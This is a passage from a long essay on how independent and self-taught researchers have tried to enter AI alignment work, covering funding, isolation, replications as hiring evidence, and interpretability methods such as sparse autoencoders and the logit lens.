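| May – December 2018 | Improvements to a program by Ought, a research organisation that had not hired him | Part-time job |
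| December 2018 – February 2019 | His own program of the same kind | Paul Christiano |
| June 2019 – February 2020 | Experiments on training AI when its overseer makes mistakes | Paul Christiano, until January |

The last three projects all built on ideas of Christiano's. Ought's program imitated an arrangement in which a person answers a hard question by passing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can pass smaller parts to further copies. Möhn's final project concerned a training method based on the same idea, called iterated distillation and amplification:

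1. A person, the overseer, splits a question into easier parts, and an AI answers them.
2. The overseer combines the answers into an answer to the whole question.
3. The AI learns to give that combined answer directly.
4. The improved AI now answers the parts of harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Möhn trained a tiny model on easy tasks to see how the overseer's failure rate affected the model's learning. Mistakes could add up quickly. If a question splits into four parts, and each of those into four more, the system must answer 21 questions, including the original. If a single mistake spoils the result and each answer is right 99% of the time, the final answer is right about 81% of the time. At 95%, it is right only about 34% of the time. These figures are invented, and a real system might catch some of the mistakes.

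It was a reasonable question, but hardly anybody on LessWrong responded. The four posts about this work listed on his profile, rmoehn, scored between 5 and 23 karma and drew no comments, while his farewell post scored 152 and drew 19 comments. The low scores don't show that the research was bad. But Habryka had said that one of the main reasons for funding Wentworth was the replies his posts received, and Möhn had no replies to show.

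### How each problem made the others worse

Möhn considered money the main requirement because it gave him time. Christiano funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. Möhn had settled on $5,000 a month, the same rate that the Long-Term Future Fund later paid Shimi. He thought this sounded like a lot to a student but not much to a software developer. He had to pay his own social insurance, take time off to do his accounts and taxes, and save for periods without a grant.

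He spent months of the funded time on study, including the basics of machine learning, which he had already learned and forgotten twice. This left less time for research, and he judged that his results "weren't obviously good enough" for Christiano to keep paying. He also lost time to what he called dawdling. He noticed the problem at the end of 2019, probably later than a supervisor would have, and had it under control early the next year, after the grant had ended.

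Möhn then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and a fund run by the EA Foundation, and both rejected him. He thought he lacked good enough relationships with people who could have convinced the fund managers of his potential. He lived far from the places where alignment researchers gather, and for family reasons he did not want to move. He could have met researchers at summer schools and conferences, but he missed the best ones and felt he didn't have the time or money for the rest.

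In early 2020 he had a chance to join the AI Safety Camp in Toronto, a programme where small teams do research together. The camp accepted him and chose his proposal for one of its teams, which would have given him collaborators and something to show funders. But he couldn't find the money to support himself from March to May, when the camp took place.

Möhn moved from interruptions to planning, and then to Christiano's ideas. Each move put him among different researchers, and he had to rebuild his knowledge and contacts more or less from scratch. He had chosen the planning program because he hoped an employer would like it, but switching to it may have made him harder to hire later.

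Möhn also doubted that his research was useful. He could tell whether his software worked, but he was always unsure about his research. He knew that more feedback would help, and that he would need more time and better relationships to get it.

Two weeks after publishing this diagnosis, Möhn added that his biggest strategic mistake had been to aim for results and a job from the start, when he should have spent 2016 to 2018 on the basics of machine learning. By December he thought that starting with projects might have been fine if he had kept to one area, perhaps programming language theory, which already interested him. In 2021 he added that he would then also have kept building relationships with researchers in that area. The later explanation is more convincing, because two more years of private study would have filled the gaps in his knowledge but would not have helped him get to know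 more people.

He could have returned to part-time work, filled the gaps and tried again, but he didn't feel like it after four years of doing what he thought he should do. He helped run admissions for a later AI Safety Camp and became a software developer at Spark Wave.

### Hobbhahn's paradox

Marius Hobbhahn, the PhD student who wrote *Some advice on independent research* in 2022, thought that working alone had very uneven results. An independent researcher has to set an agenda, know how to do research, keep working without a boss, and notice and correct their own mistakes. Few people start with these skills. In a PhD or a company's research team, mentors make sure that people acquire them. But institutions usually want to hire people who already have the skills, and people who lack them will probably do poor research alone unless they have a mentor or unusual talent.

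Hobbhahn described what he guessed was the usual course of an independent project. Someone excited about alignment writes a proposal, and a funder with a general knowledge of the field finds it plausible. The researcher makes some progress, then meets obstacles that are bigger than they first looked, and narrows the project to get around them. The narrower project is still too ambitious, so they reduce it to one small question. When the grant is nearly over, they write up and publish the unfinished work. Readers are encouraging, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to other things.

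He allowed several exceptions. Independent research can suit master's or PhD students who already have research experience and want to try alignment on the side. It can also suit people whose agenda no existing group pursues, and he gave Wentworth as an example. The other exceptions were people who don't want a full-time job, people who need to live in a particular place, and good researchers for whom there are not enough jobs.

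Möhn had one of these reasons, since he wanted to stay in Kagoshima and knew of no alignment organisation that would hire him remotely. Byrnes had stayed in Boston for much the same reason. But someone who works alone because of where they live still has to learn how to do research, and Byrnes, unlike Möhn, had already learned during a physics PhD.

The first half of the paradox, that good researchers can get hired, is less true now than in 2022. Applications to MATS, the training programme where Turner has supervised, rose about twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and its admission rate is nearly as low as Harvard's. MATS followed up a 2024 group that had stayed on for an extension of the programme and found that 75% had published something. Five months after MATS, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were in PhD programmes, 6%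 were at technical safety organisations and 17% had not found work. The sample was only 18 people, so each accounts for nearly six percentage points, but it is hard to believe that everyone without a job lacked the ability.

Later evidence better supports the second half, about mentoring. In one evaluation by MATS, 38% of participants called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme. A software engineer who began full-time alignment research in January 2026 works with Wentworth on natural abstractions. The engineer finds that a few hours of Wentworth's explanations provide about a week's worth of material to think through, whereas Möhn had to work out for himself what to study next.

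Hobbhahn's main advice to beginners was to decide whether they wanted to produce research or to learn. When he talked with people planning independent research, he often found that they really wanted to understand and reproduce existing work. One reader agreed from experience, having tried to do something entirely original straight away without knowing the field well enough to tell what was new. The reader became discouraged and put off doing more for a long time.

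Another software engineer did things in the order Möhn wished he had. This engineer also had only a bachelor's degree in computer science, from a university ranked around 1,000th in the world, and no machine learning experience beyond half an online course. An upskilling grant from the Long-Term Future Fund paid 75% of the engineer's previous salary for some months of study, plus a budget for tutors. The engineer asked people at AI labs which subjects to study, and dropped a full linear algebra course that had at first seemed necessary. Within five months, MATS had offered the engineer a place. This is only one case, but the engineer had people to explain the material and to say what could be skipped, and Möhn had neither.

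Hobbhahn also recommended writing two or three pages about a project's goal, steps and relation to earlier work, and asking a more experienced researcher whether the project was worth doing. He urged people to commit to publishing even if nothing worked, because university students get a degree, but as an independent researcher you have "to make the certificate yourself".

### A programmer and a game developer in 2023

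In May 2023 a programmer explained on LessWrong why they were not yet working on alignment full time. They had a bachelor's degree in computer science, a minor in mathematics and a comfortable remote job that left them tired. They slept badly, and taking their attention disorder medication to do research in the evening made their sleep worse. They had also spent what they called an embarrassingly long time trying to get rich enough to fund themselves.

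The usual advice was to write on LessWrong until somebody noticed. The programmer was interested in Wentworth's ideas about abstraction, but feared that publishing any good idea of their own might also help companies build more powerful AI. If they kept such ideas private, funders would have nothing to judge. Public notes on textbooks would be safe, but the programmer thought these mostly showed conscientiousness, not talent for research.

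Readers disagreed about the risk. One wrote that people should mainly avoid research that would be bad for others to know about. The programmer answered that some research might be both dangerous and essential. Most beginners probably don't need to worry about this yet, because an idea that hasn't persuaded a funder is unlikely to help a large AI company much.

A guest manager of the Long-Term Future Fund replied that the fund was often keen to pay people for about six months to try alignment research, at 70% of what they could earn in industry. The discount was meant to deter people who only wanted the money. Another commenter, who was married with two children, found grants of six to twelve months far too insecure. A third calculated that the roughly $10 million the fund had given out the year before would support only 100 researchers at $100,000 each, even if it funded nothing else. Others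 warned that grants had become harder to get since the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had been major donors.

The programmer took hope from Tamsin Leake, who had gone from making independent games to living on a grant and running an alignment nonprofit in a "shockingly short timespan". Leake announced the organisation in *Orthogonal* while the Long-Term Future Fund was paying her. It would be based in Europe and work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agency. She expected significant progress within "months to years" and wrote that several promising researchers intended to join full time. Its plans for hiring and a fellowship depended on raising more money. A 2024 copy of her LessWrong profile describes her as the organisation's co-founder and head of research.

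Leake shared the programmer's fear of helping AI companies, and planned to publish mostly in unlisted posts, which only people with the link can read. But she already had a funder when she announced this policy. Unlisted posts are barely more useful than private notes to someone still trying to get noticed.

Leake's speed is also weak evidence of other newcomers' chances, because a game developer who runs a nonprofit is easy to notice, while few people who tried something similar and failed have written about it as fully as Möhn did.

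### Strain, loneliness and insecure income

There seems to be no survey of independent alignment researchers alone, so most of the figures come from the wider field. In June 2026 Luisa Rodriguez interviewed Spencer Greenberg, founder of ClearerThinking.org, for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Greenberg's team had surveyed people working on AI risk, animal welfare and similar causes. Each question got between 60 and 110 answers, and the respondents were mostly aged 25 to 45.

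The median respondent reported six different psychological difficulties. The most common was trouble switching off from work, at 68%, followed by impostor syndrome (the secret fear of not being good enough for one's position) at 60% and burnout at 59%. Loneliness or isolation affected 32%. Few people appeared to have a clinical disorder, but 52% said that these difficulties harmed their productivity at least moderately, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. People who are struggling may have been more likely to answer, so the true rates could be lower.

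Loneliness seems to be more common among people far from the main centres. In a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, more than half were still hoping for a first job in AI safety. Of the 36 who answered the question about loneliness, 14 had often or always felt lonely or disconnected while pursuing a career in the field, and another 12 sometimes had. Those who wanted to do technical work rated a lack of mentors as the worst obstacle, at 3.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, and rated money much lower, at 1.9.

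A reader on the EA Forum suspected that it was partly flattering to attribute the strain to days spent thinking about catastrophe, and compared Greenberg's results with surveys of young academics. In *Nature*'s international survey of 7,600 postdoctoral researchers, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns, slightly more than the 45% in Greenberg's survey.

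Another reader objected that young academics suffer from bad pay and a shortage of permanent jobs, whereas AI safety is well funded, so if its workers are just as unhappy, the subject itself must be a large part of the reason. But many jobs in AI safety are insecure too. AI safety organisations employed the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, according to one estimate from 2025, while organisers of training programmes expected to offer 2,000 to 2,500 research fellowships in 2026. Many of these fellowships last only a few months, after which the fellow has to apply for something else.

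Insecure work explains Möhn's departure better than fear of AI does. He repeatedly mentions money, time and lack of feedback, but never being frightened of AI. Other independent researchers have described similar practical problems. One said that short funding was an issue but that "the biggest thing is working alone", and missed having someone to proofread, make graphics and promote the work. Another had worked for a long time on old computers that sometimes broke down. A mid-career worker considering a grant asked how people living on grants handled healthcare, pensions and tax, having found surprisingly few answers online.

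### Shared offices, writing groups and paperwork

To ease his isolation, Möhn started an online writing group for alignment researchers in October 2019 and kept a calendar of events so that he wouldn't miss any more. He didn't report whether the group improved anyone's work. His funding ran out three months after the group started.

Others have also praised shared offices. Participants in a 2024 fellowship run by PIBBSS, which brings people from other sciences into alignment, particularly valued working at LISA, a London office that several AI safety groups share. One called it "definitely an improvement over working from home". *Retrospective 12 [sic] Months Since MIRI* describes attending a machine-learning course called ARENA at LISA, and calls the office excellent for both productivity and mental health. The writer sometimes improved half-formed ideas while explaining them to people there,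 and within a few weeks the ideas had grown into a research project.

Neither account compares people in an office with similar people who stayed at home, and both come from people who were also on a structured programme. The same writer easily worked and enjoyed ten-hour days at LISA, but being around people who work like that may not help those who can't switch off. In *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, somebody who spent the summer of 2026 at Constellation, an office used by many of the main AI safety organisations, reported a fair amount of burnout there.

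Offices also tend to be where researchers already are. San Francisco has Mox, a large community space for people working on AI safety, but someone in Kagoshima would have to travel nearly 1,000 kilometres to reach the volunteers of AI Safety Tokyo. Koskinen, who directs the Tokyo group and whose group would benefit from more funding, estimates in *Case for funding AI safety in Japan* that Japanese groups and independent researchers are about $2.1 million short, although employing a researcher in Japan costs roughly half as much as in the United States.

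Problems with paperwork are easier to fix than loneliness. Ashgro, an American charity, receives a researcher's grant, employs the researcher and handles the accounts, legal work and tax compliance. It can also accept money from foundations that give only to registered charities. According to its *FAQs*, Ashgro usually keeps 5 to 10% of a project's income and works with people in most countries. At Möhn's old rate, its share would be $3,000 to $6,000 a year. The researcher still has to win the grant and find another when it runs out.

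Möhn now works for Ashgro, and his profile on Lightcone Infrastructure's forum describes him as an operations associate. An Ashgro job advertisement for another associate gives the future manager's name as Richard. The advertised duties include invoicing the British government and finding out why a set of grants has not been paid. When he left research in 2020, Möhn listed operations and, probably, management among the kinds of work he would find fun.

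## Replications posted online as evidence for employers

Möhn's planning program didn't get him a job, but trying to impress an employer with code was sensible, because an organisation that runs experiments on AI wants people who can get an experiment to work. Wentworth and Byrnes, by contrast, wrote mostly about ideas and got grants.

A newcomer can show this ability by replicating a published experiment (repeating it to see whether the result comes out the same) and posting the code and an account of what happened. A replication doesn't require an original idea, and a stranger can check its result against the published one.

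### Matthew Rahtz's eight months of debugging

Matthew Rahtz described one such attempt in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), an essay on his website. He had heard that reproducing papers was a good way to improve at machine learning. He had done machine-learning projects before and could use his university's computing cluster, so he wasn't a complete outsider. But he seems to have been new to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a reward.

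He chose a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind. Normally a programmer writes the formula for the reward. Their method learns the reward from people's choices:

1. The system acts, and a person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one.
2. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to give higher scores to the kind of behaviour that the person picks.
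3. The system trains on the predicted rewards, and the cycle repeats with new clips.

The predictor turns its scores into a forecast of the person's choice:

P(person picks clip 1) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If they are 2 and 1, the predicted probability that the person picks the first clip is about 73%. If the person picks the second, training raises its predicted reward and lowers the first clip's.

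Rahtz finished a basic version, but it failed to learn, and he spent a couple of months finding out why. He had put the images on a standard scale for the main system but forgotten to do the same for the reward predictor. The mistake was hard to notice because the predictor still forecast the choices accurately. He got a clue when he gave the system the difference between successive frames instead of the frames themselves, and it did much better than he could explain. Subtracting frames removes the static background, which suggested that the pixel values were scaled wrongly.

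Another mistake involved dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The predictor is supposed to treat both clips identically, but Rahtz's version switched off different parts for each. When he corrected this, training stopped working, although the predictor looked as accurate as before.

He expected the project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight. Getting the program to work in even a simple test world took four times as long as writing it. He spent about $850 on computing. Near the end, he discovered that settings he had trusted worked in only one run out of three, so his earlier success had been partly luck. At that success rate, three new runs would all fail about 30% of the time.

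### What the essay told a recruiter

The essay shows how Rahtz looks for a fault, as well as that he could eventually get the method to work, which a finished program would have shown on its own. At first he would guess at the cause, start a ten-hour run and check it the next morning, and he could lose a week this way. Later he spent up to an hour listing possible causes before each run, and sometimes several days thinking without running anything. He kept a log of his hypotheses and what he wanted to learn from each run.

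He also said that he had set out to become a better researcher, but his research ability had improved little, while his engineering had improved a lot. He thought he might have done better to read influential papers and write summaries and criticisms of them, which is close to what Soares and Turner did.

The recruiter was Rohin Shah, who was choosing interns for the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. According to CHAI's *Rohin Shah*, he was a PhD student until 2020 and later a research scientist at DeepMind. In a 2022 forum discussion about self-taught engineers, Shah recalled that Rahtz's essay was easily enough for an interview and "went most of the way to the 'should hire' bar". He added that it would have been enough for an interview at DeepMind too. Shah now leads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment, according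 to the summary of an interview Wiblin recorded with him in December 2025.

CHAI then supported Rahtz's work on *An Extensible Interactive Interface for Agent Design* (2019), which thanks Shah for comments. By January 2022 Rahtz was at DeepMind, where he was first author of a paper on a related problem, *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022). The team trained a system to collect apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena carefully, so that a network could learn to predict what would happen there. One contractor then spent ten hours rating imagined scenes. The system behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times less often during training than one that learned by ordinary trial and error. Two of Rahtz's co-authors, Jan Leike and Shane Legg, had also co-written the paper he reproduced in 2018.

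Shah's comment is unusually good evidence because most employers never say publicly which piece of writing persuaded them. But it concerns an internship, which is a smaller risk for an employer than a permanent job. An intern who does poorly leaves after a few months, and CHAI could watch Rahtz work in the meantime, much as MIRI watched Soares at its workshop.

### Cunningham and Riggs replicate a forum post

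Hoagy Cunningham and Logan Riggs also began with somebody else's experiment, but theirs came from the Alignment Forum. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, who worked at the AI company Conjecture, posted a report there on a technique for finding the separate concepts inside a neural network. Their code was proprietary, and the technique worked on simulated data but less well on real models.

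Cunningham had been posting on LessWrong since 2019, and in 2022 wrote a long account of trying to rebuild EfficientZero, a system that learns video games from relatively little play. In June 2023, in *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, Cunningham and Riggs reported reproducing the simulated part of Sharkey's work and released their own code so that others could test and extend it. Sharkey had answered their questions. They listed their next steps and invited anyone interested in similar work to contact them.

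Two weeks later, *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Small Transformers* reported the same core results on small language models that the replicators had trained. The scores and comment counts below come from a later copy of Cunningham's profile on Lightcone Infrastructure's forum.

| Date in 2023 | Subject of the post | Karma | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Replication on simulated data | 24 | 0 |
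| 16 June | Replication on small language models | 52 | 0 |
| 17 July | Automated test of whether the concepts make sense | 57 | 1 |
| 21 September | Summary of the finished paper | 159 | 8 |

Sharkey became a co-author of the paper, along with Aidan Ewart and Robert Huben.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers would like to understand what a language model is computing by examining its neurons, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation, called superposition, is that the model has more concepts, or features, than neurons, so it represents each feature as a pattern across many neurons, and the patterns overlap. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) tried to recover those patterns.

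A sparse autoencoder is a small network that takes a list of numbers, **x**, from inside the model, describes it as a mixture of a few features, and then rebuilds the list from that description:

**c** = ReLU(M**x** + **b**)

**x̂** = Mᵀ**c**

Each row of M is the pattern for one feature. The list **c** gives the strength of each feature, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, **b** is an adjustment that the autoencoder learns, and **x̂** is the rebuilt list. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

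L = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α‖**c**‖₁

The first term measures how much the rebuilt list differs from the original. The second adds up the feature strengths, so each feature the autoencoder uses increases the loss. The researcher chooses α, the weight on the second term.

Suppose a model has only two internal numbers and must keep track of three features. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

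| Feature | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Personal names | 1 | 0 |
| Legal terms | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Apostrophes | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A legal term at strength 2 sets the two numbers to −1 and 1.73. The first number alone is ambiguous, because an apostrophe at strength 2 would also set it to −1. With **b** at zero, the autoencoder compares the pair with each direction and gets −1, 2 and −1. ReLU replaces the negative values with zero, leaving 0, 2 and 0, which correctly represents a legal term at strength 2 and nothing else.

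Without the second term, the autoencoder could learn a worse answer. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of 1, 3 and 1 would rebuild the original numbers just as well. But those strengths total 5 instead of 2, so with α at 0.1 the loss is 0.5 instead of 0.2.

The example also shows why features have to be rare. If a name and a legal term occur together, each at strength 1, the same autoencoder gives each a value of only 0.5.

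Cunningham and colleagues applied the method mainly to two small open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. To test whether the features made sense, they had GPT-4 describe what each feature detected, based on text that activated it. A language model then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and actual responses. A feature for words beginning with "w" scored 0.55, one for legal terms 0.19, and one for "actions performed by a subject or object" −0.11, which is worse than chance.

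In the early layers, the features scored well above individual neurons and several older mathematical methods on average. The advantage shrank in later layers and almost vanished in the last one. The authors suggested that the autoencoder might work less well there, or that GPT-4 might be bad at describing the more complicated features.

They also tested features by changing them. Removing one that responded to apostrophes mainly made the model less likely to predict an "s" next, as one would expect from words like "let's". This is better evidence than a description that sounds right, because it shows that the model was using the feature.

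### From the paper to Anthropic and to grants

The paper lists Cunningham under EleutherAI, an open research group, and MATS, and Riggs under EleutherAI alone. Both gave Gmail addresses. The affiliations show that neither had a post at a university or an established laboratory, but not what degrees they had. Cunningham had earlier applied to a DeepMind alignment team, which filled its few places with other people.

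Cunningham later joined Anthropic. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of how Anthropic's language models work, lists Cunningham and Andy Jones, an Anthropic engineer, among its authors, according to the citation in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*. Anthropic does not seem to have explained why it hired Cunningham, but it was working on the same topic. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic had also replicated Sharkey's experiment, and Anthropic published its own paper on sparse autoencoders a few weeks after Cunningham's. Anthropic (2024) reported that its interpretability team had hired 10 people in 2023 and grown to 17.

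The posts probably helped by leading to the paper, which was much stronger evidence. They are unlikely to have won Cunningham the place at MATS, since the first one already mentions working "in the lead-up to SERI MATS", as the programme was then called.

Empirical work doesn't always lead to a job, and Riggs, for example, continued on grants. Longterm Wiki's *6 month salary for further pursuing sparse autoencoders for automatic feature finding* links a Long-Term Future Fund grant to a 2024 record showing $40,000 for six months. Riggs, writing on Manifund as Logan Riggs Smith, now describes researching tensor networks in the hope of building language models that are easier to understand from the start.

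### Sparse autoencoders in 2026

The method became popular quickly. The paper by Cunningham and colleagues has more than 1,000 citations, and researchers have since used sparse autoencoders to remove knowledge from models, steer their refusals and filter training data. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey from October, cites work on all three uses.

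The practical value of autoencoders is more doubtful. According to the abstract on the MATS website, a 2025 study found that simpler methods achieved similar results to autoencoders in probing, which means detecting a property of a text from a model's internal activity. The researchers said autoencoders might still be useful for other tasks.

One known fault comes from the loss function. The word "apple" could activate one feature for words beginning with "a" and another for apples. The loss is lower if the autoencoder folds the first into the second, but then the feature for "a" fails to respond to a word it should detect. Researchers call this feature absorption. On LessWrong, Riggs has acknowledged the problem and conceded that the field may have gone wrong with the method, though not for the reasons given in a paper discussed there. Others are still trying to fix the problem, as in *Improving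 Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026).

The 2023 work is still evidence of skill despite these doubts. Cunningham and Riggs got a difficult method running, published code that others could use and tested their features against alternatives. An employer who wanted those abilities could be right to hire them for it even if researchers later abandoned the method, just as Habryka could be right about Turner while doubting AUP.

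### A pull request, a project and a ten-hour task

Two years before Cunningham's paper, Jones (2021) set out a public test for engineers in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers*. He asked whether, with a few weeks' work, they could write a new feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library. An outsider proposes such a change in a pull request, which the library's maintainers review before accepting. Jones chose this test because it was very close to what he and his colleagues did all day.

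The only firm requirements Jones saw for Anthropic's engineers were being great at software and easy to get on with. He did not ask for a degree. In a later comment, he estimated that someone who already knew calculus, linear algebra and probability could learn the necessary machine learning in a few months of full-time work.

The other half of Jones's test was to give a thoughtful answer about AI and the future. One reader objected that this would favour good talkers, and that applicants could now rehearse their answers. Jones replied that he meant people to apply the test to themselves and was not describing the interview.

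The test was open to people without credentials but very demanding. A self-taught web programmer wrote underneath that they had spent four frustrating years trying to get into AI safety. Anthropic also required people to work in person, which would have ruled out someone in Möhn's position however good their code was.

An accepted pull request is probably better evidence than a replication, because the maintainers don't know the author and will have to maintain the code. But Jones only asked whether people could write a pull request, and a replication is better evidence of whether someone can run an experiment.

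Hobbhahn asked for something closer to a replication. He had founded Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive people, after several organisations interviewed him in 2022 and none made him an offer. In *Experiences and learnings from both sides of the AI safety job market* (2023), he compared two imaginary applicants for an interpretability job. Both know machine learning and have good ideas, but one has also spent three months on an interpretability project and published the code. Hobbhahn thought an employer could assess this applicant much better, because the project shows that they have technical skill, can finish and write up what they start, and probably enjoy the work. The three months matter a lot even compared with the roughly five years of education that both applicants share.

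People had also contacted Hobbhahn several times about jobs or projects, and almost always mentioned one of his blog posts as the reason.

Hobbhahn had by then conducted perhaps 70 to 100 interviews in a year and thought the process mostly picked the right people. He first wrote that an applicant rejected without an interview clearly wasn't ready. Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's interpretability team according to 80,000 Hours, objected that choosing people from CVs is very unreliable and tends to favour credentials. Nanda gives MATS applicants a ten-hour task and accepts many who look mediocre on paper. Hobbhahn then softened his text. His original claim had assumed that employers always notice skill, but a good self-taught applicant may be rejected before getting an interview in which to show it.

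### Whether laboratories require degrees

Employers discussed degrees most openly in 2022. In the forum discussion where Shah praised Rahtz's essay, one participant wrote that Anthropic, OpenAI's safety team and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that runs alignment experiments, had all hired self-taught machine-learning engineers. Beth Barnes, who had funded Byrnes, knew of people OpenAI or Anthropic had hired without even an undergraduate degree.

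DeepMind was more formal. Shah said it would happily hire self-taught people as research engineers but probably not as research scientists, for whom it asked for a PhD or equivalent practical experience. Barnes and others thought it also gave engineers less freedom to lead projects. Shah disagreed and could name two engineers who were leading safety projects. He expected people with PhDs to lead most projects anywhere, because they are usually better at it.

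Such direct statements seem rarer in 2025 and 2026, when many applicants instead gather their evidence through a training programme. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports 446 fellows over four years, with about 80% of former fellows working directly in AI safety or security. These figures come from the programme's own advertisement, and they don't show how the fellows would have done without the programme.

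The MATS programme removes some of the difficulties Rahtz faced. According to *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, fellows get a mentor, $5,000 a month to live on and $8,000 a month for computing. Rahtz had spent a little over $100 a month on computing and was horrified by the total.

In *Where do MATS alumni go?*, a survey of former fellows, 32 people credited the programme with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV, 24 with providing professional connections and 21 with a reference from their mentor. Respondents could give several answers, and those who were doing well were probably more likely to reply. Still, almost as many mentioned their CV as their skills, so a place at MATS is itself becoming a credential.

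### What the forum added to the code

Rahtz did not need a forum. He posted his essay on his own website, and the important thing was that Shah read it. LessWrong users later found the essay useful too. For example, one self-taught user, who wrote *Pong from pixels without reading Pong from Pixels*, turned to it for advice after training their first game-playing system.

Cunningham and Riggs gained more from the forums, where they found an unfinished problem and authors willing to answer questions, one of whom joined their paper. Someone from Anthropic also commented there that the company was working on very similar things. A beginner reading only journals would have heard about this work much later.

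Karma and comments contributed little. The first replication received 24 karma and no comments, hardly a better response than Möhn's best research post got. But Cunningham and Riggs were reproducing a result that other researchers wanted to build on, so their code was useful even to people who didn't reply.

A good reference can replace much of this evidence. Shah said in 2022 that if he thought someone was worth interviewing, DeepMind would interview them, and that skill would mostly decide the outcome after that. For an applicant who knows nobody like Shah, public code is the best substitute, and a clear write-up makes people more likely to look at the code.

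Code alone is less convincing evidence of skill than it was in 2018, because AI agents can now do much of the programming and debugging that took Rahtz eight months. Employers therefore have more reason to watch applicants work. Hobbhahn thought it was very hard to fake being a good machine-learning engineer for 60 minutes.

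## The logit lens and the quality of research published on forums

A stranger can check an applicant's code by running it, but much of the research on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum consists of arguments, and no expert has to approve a post before other people build on it. The logit lens, a method for reading a language model's intermediate predictions, is a good case study of how well this works because it began as a forum post and researchers have since tested it closely.

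nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, published the method on LessWrong under that pseudonym. The post gives no real name, degree or employer, so readers had only the work to judge.

### How the logit lens works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The largest version of GPT-2, the model in the post, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. It turns each token it reads into a list of 1,600 numbers, and 48 layers then adjust the list one after another. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

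nostalgebraist's idea was to do the conversion early:

1. Give the model some text and copy its internal state, **h**, after a middle layer.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation, which subtracts the average of the numbers and divides by their spread.
3. Multiply the result by the model's output matrix, W, to get a logit for every token.
4. Turn the logits into probabilities and read off the tokens with the highest ones.

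LogitLens(**h**) = LayerNorm(**h**) × W

In one of the post's examples, GPT-2 had to complete the last word of "We train GPT-3, an aut". Partway through, its top guess was "oreceptor", as in "autoreceptor", but by the end it was the correct "oregressive".

A model with only three internal numbers is enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose that each number counts in favour of one possible ending, so that multiplying by W changes nothing. (The numbers are invented, and the percentages rounded.)

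| | State | After normalisation | "oreceptor" | "oregressive" | "umn" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle layer | 4, 1, 1 | 1.41, −0.71, −0.71 | 81% | 10% | 10% |
| Last layer | 2, 5, −1 | 0, 1.22, −1.22 | 21% | 72% | 6% |

The method could easily have produced gibberish, since nobody trained the middle layers to give readable answers. nostalgebraist attributed its success to the way each layer adds to the numbers it receives instead of replacing them, which keeps their meaning roughly the same throughout. In GPT-2, the guesses typically went from nonsense to words of the right kind, then to something close to the final answer well before the last layer. nostalgebraist warned that the method shows only some of the information in the model.

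### What readers corrected

nostalgebraist first concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost at once, because after one layer the state already looked much more like the final output than like the token the model had just read. The post measured this with KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. One reader objected that KL divergence is not a true distance, and this reader and another suggested measuring from the input as well. On the new plots the jump after the first layer was far smaller, and a rare word, "plasma", stayed visible deep into the model. nostalgebraist added the plots to the post, credited both readers, and said the result resolved some of the confusion.

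Another reader thought GPT-2 had a separate output matrix, and nostalgebraist replied by citing line numbers in OpenAI's code. Both exchanges happened faster than they would have at most journals.

The readers were less good at finding earlier work. nostalgebraist had not seen the observation made elsewhere, and a commenter only later came across a paper on BERT, another language model, that had introduced essentially the same technique a few months before the post.

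### The tuned lens

In 2021 nostalgebraist tried the method on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, and found that it extracted almost nothing useful. Putting the model's last layer back in helped only partly. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues then examined the problem across many models in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). One co-author, Logan Smith of EleutherAI, is probably the Logan Riggs who replicated Sharkey's work that year.

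"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" found that the logit lens struggled on BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half the layers of those models, its top prediction was often the input token. nostalgebraist had reported that the early layers of GPT-2 almost never look like the input, so that finding does not hold for language models in general.

The lens was also biased. Averaged over a large amount of text, it gave some tokens more probability than the model's last layer did. In GPT-Neo-2.7B the bias was around 4 to 5 bits for most layers, while the final outputs of a small and a large model from the Pythia family differ by 0.0068 bits on the same measure. This undermines the idea that the lens shows a model gradually refining its prediction, because the direction of those refinements should not be predictable before seeing the text.

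Belrose and colleagues corrected the method by adjusting the state before reading it:

TunedLens(**h**) = LogitLens(A**h** + **b**)

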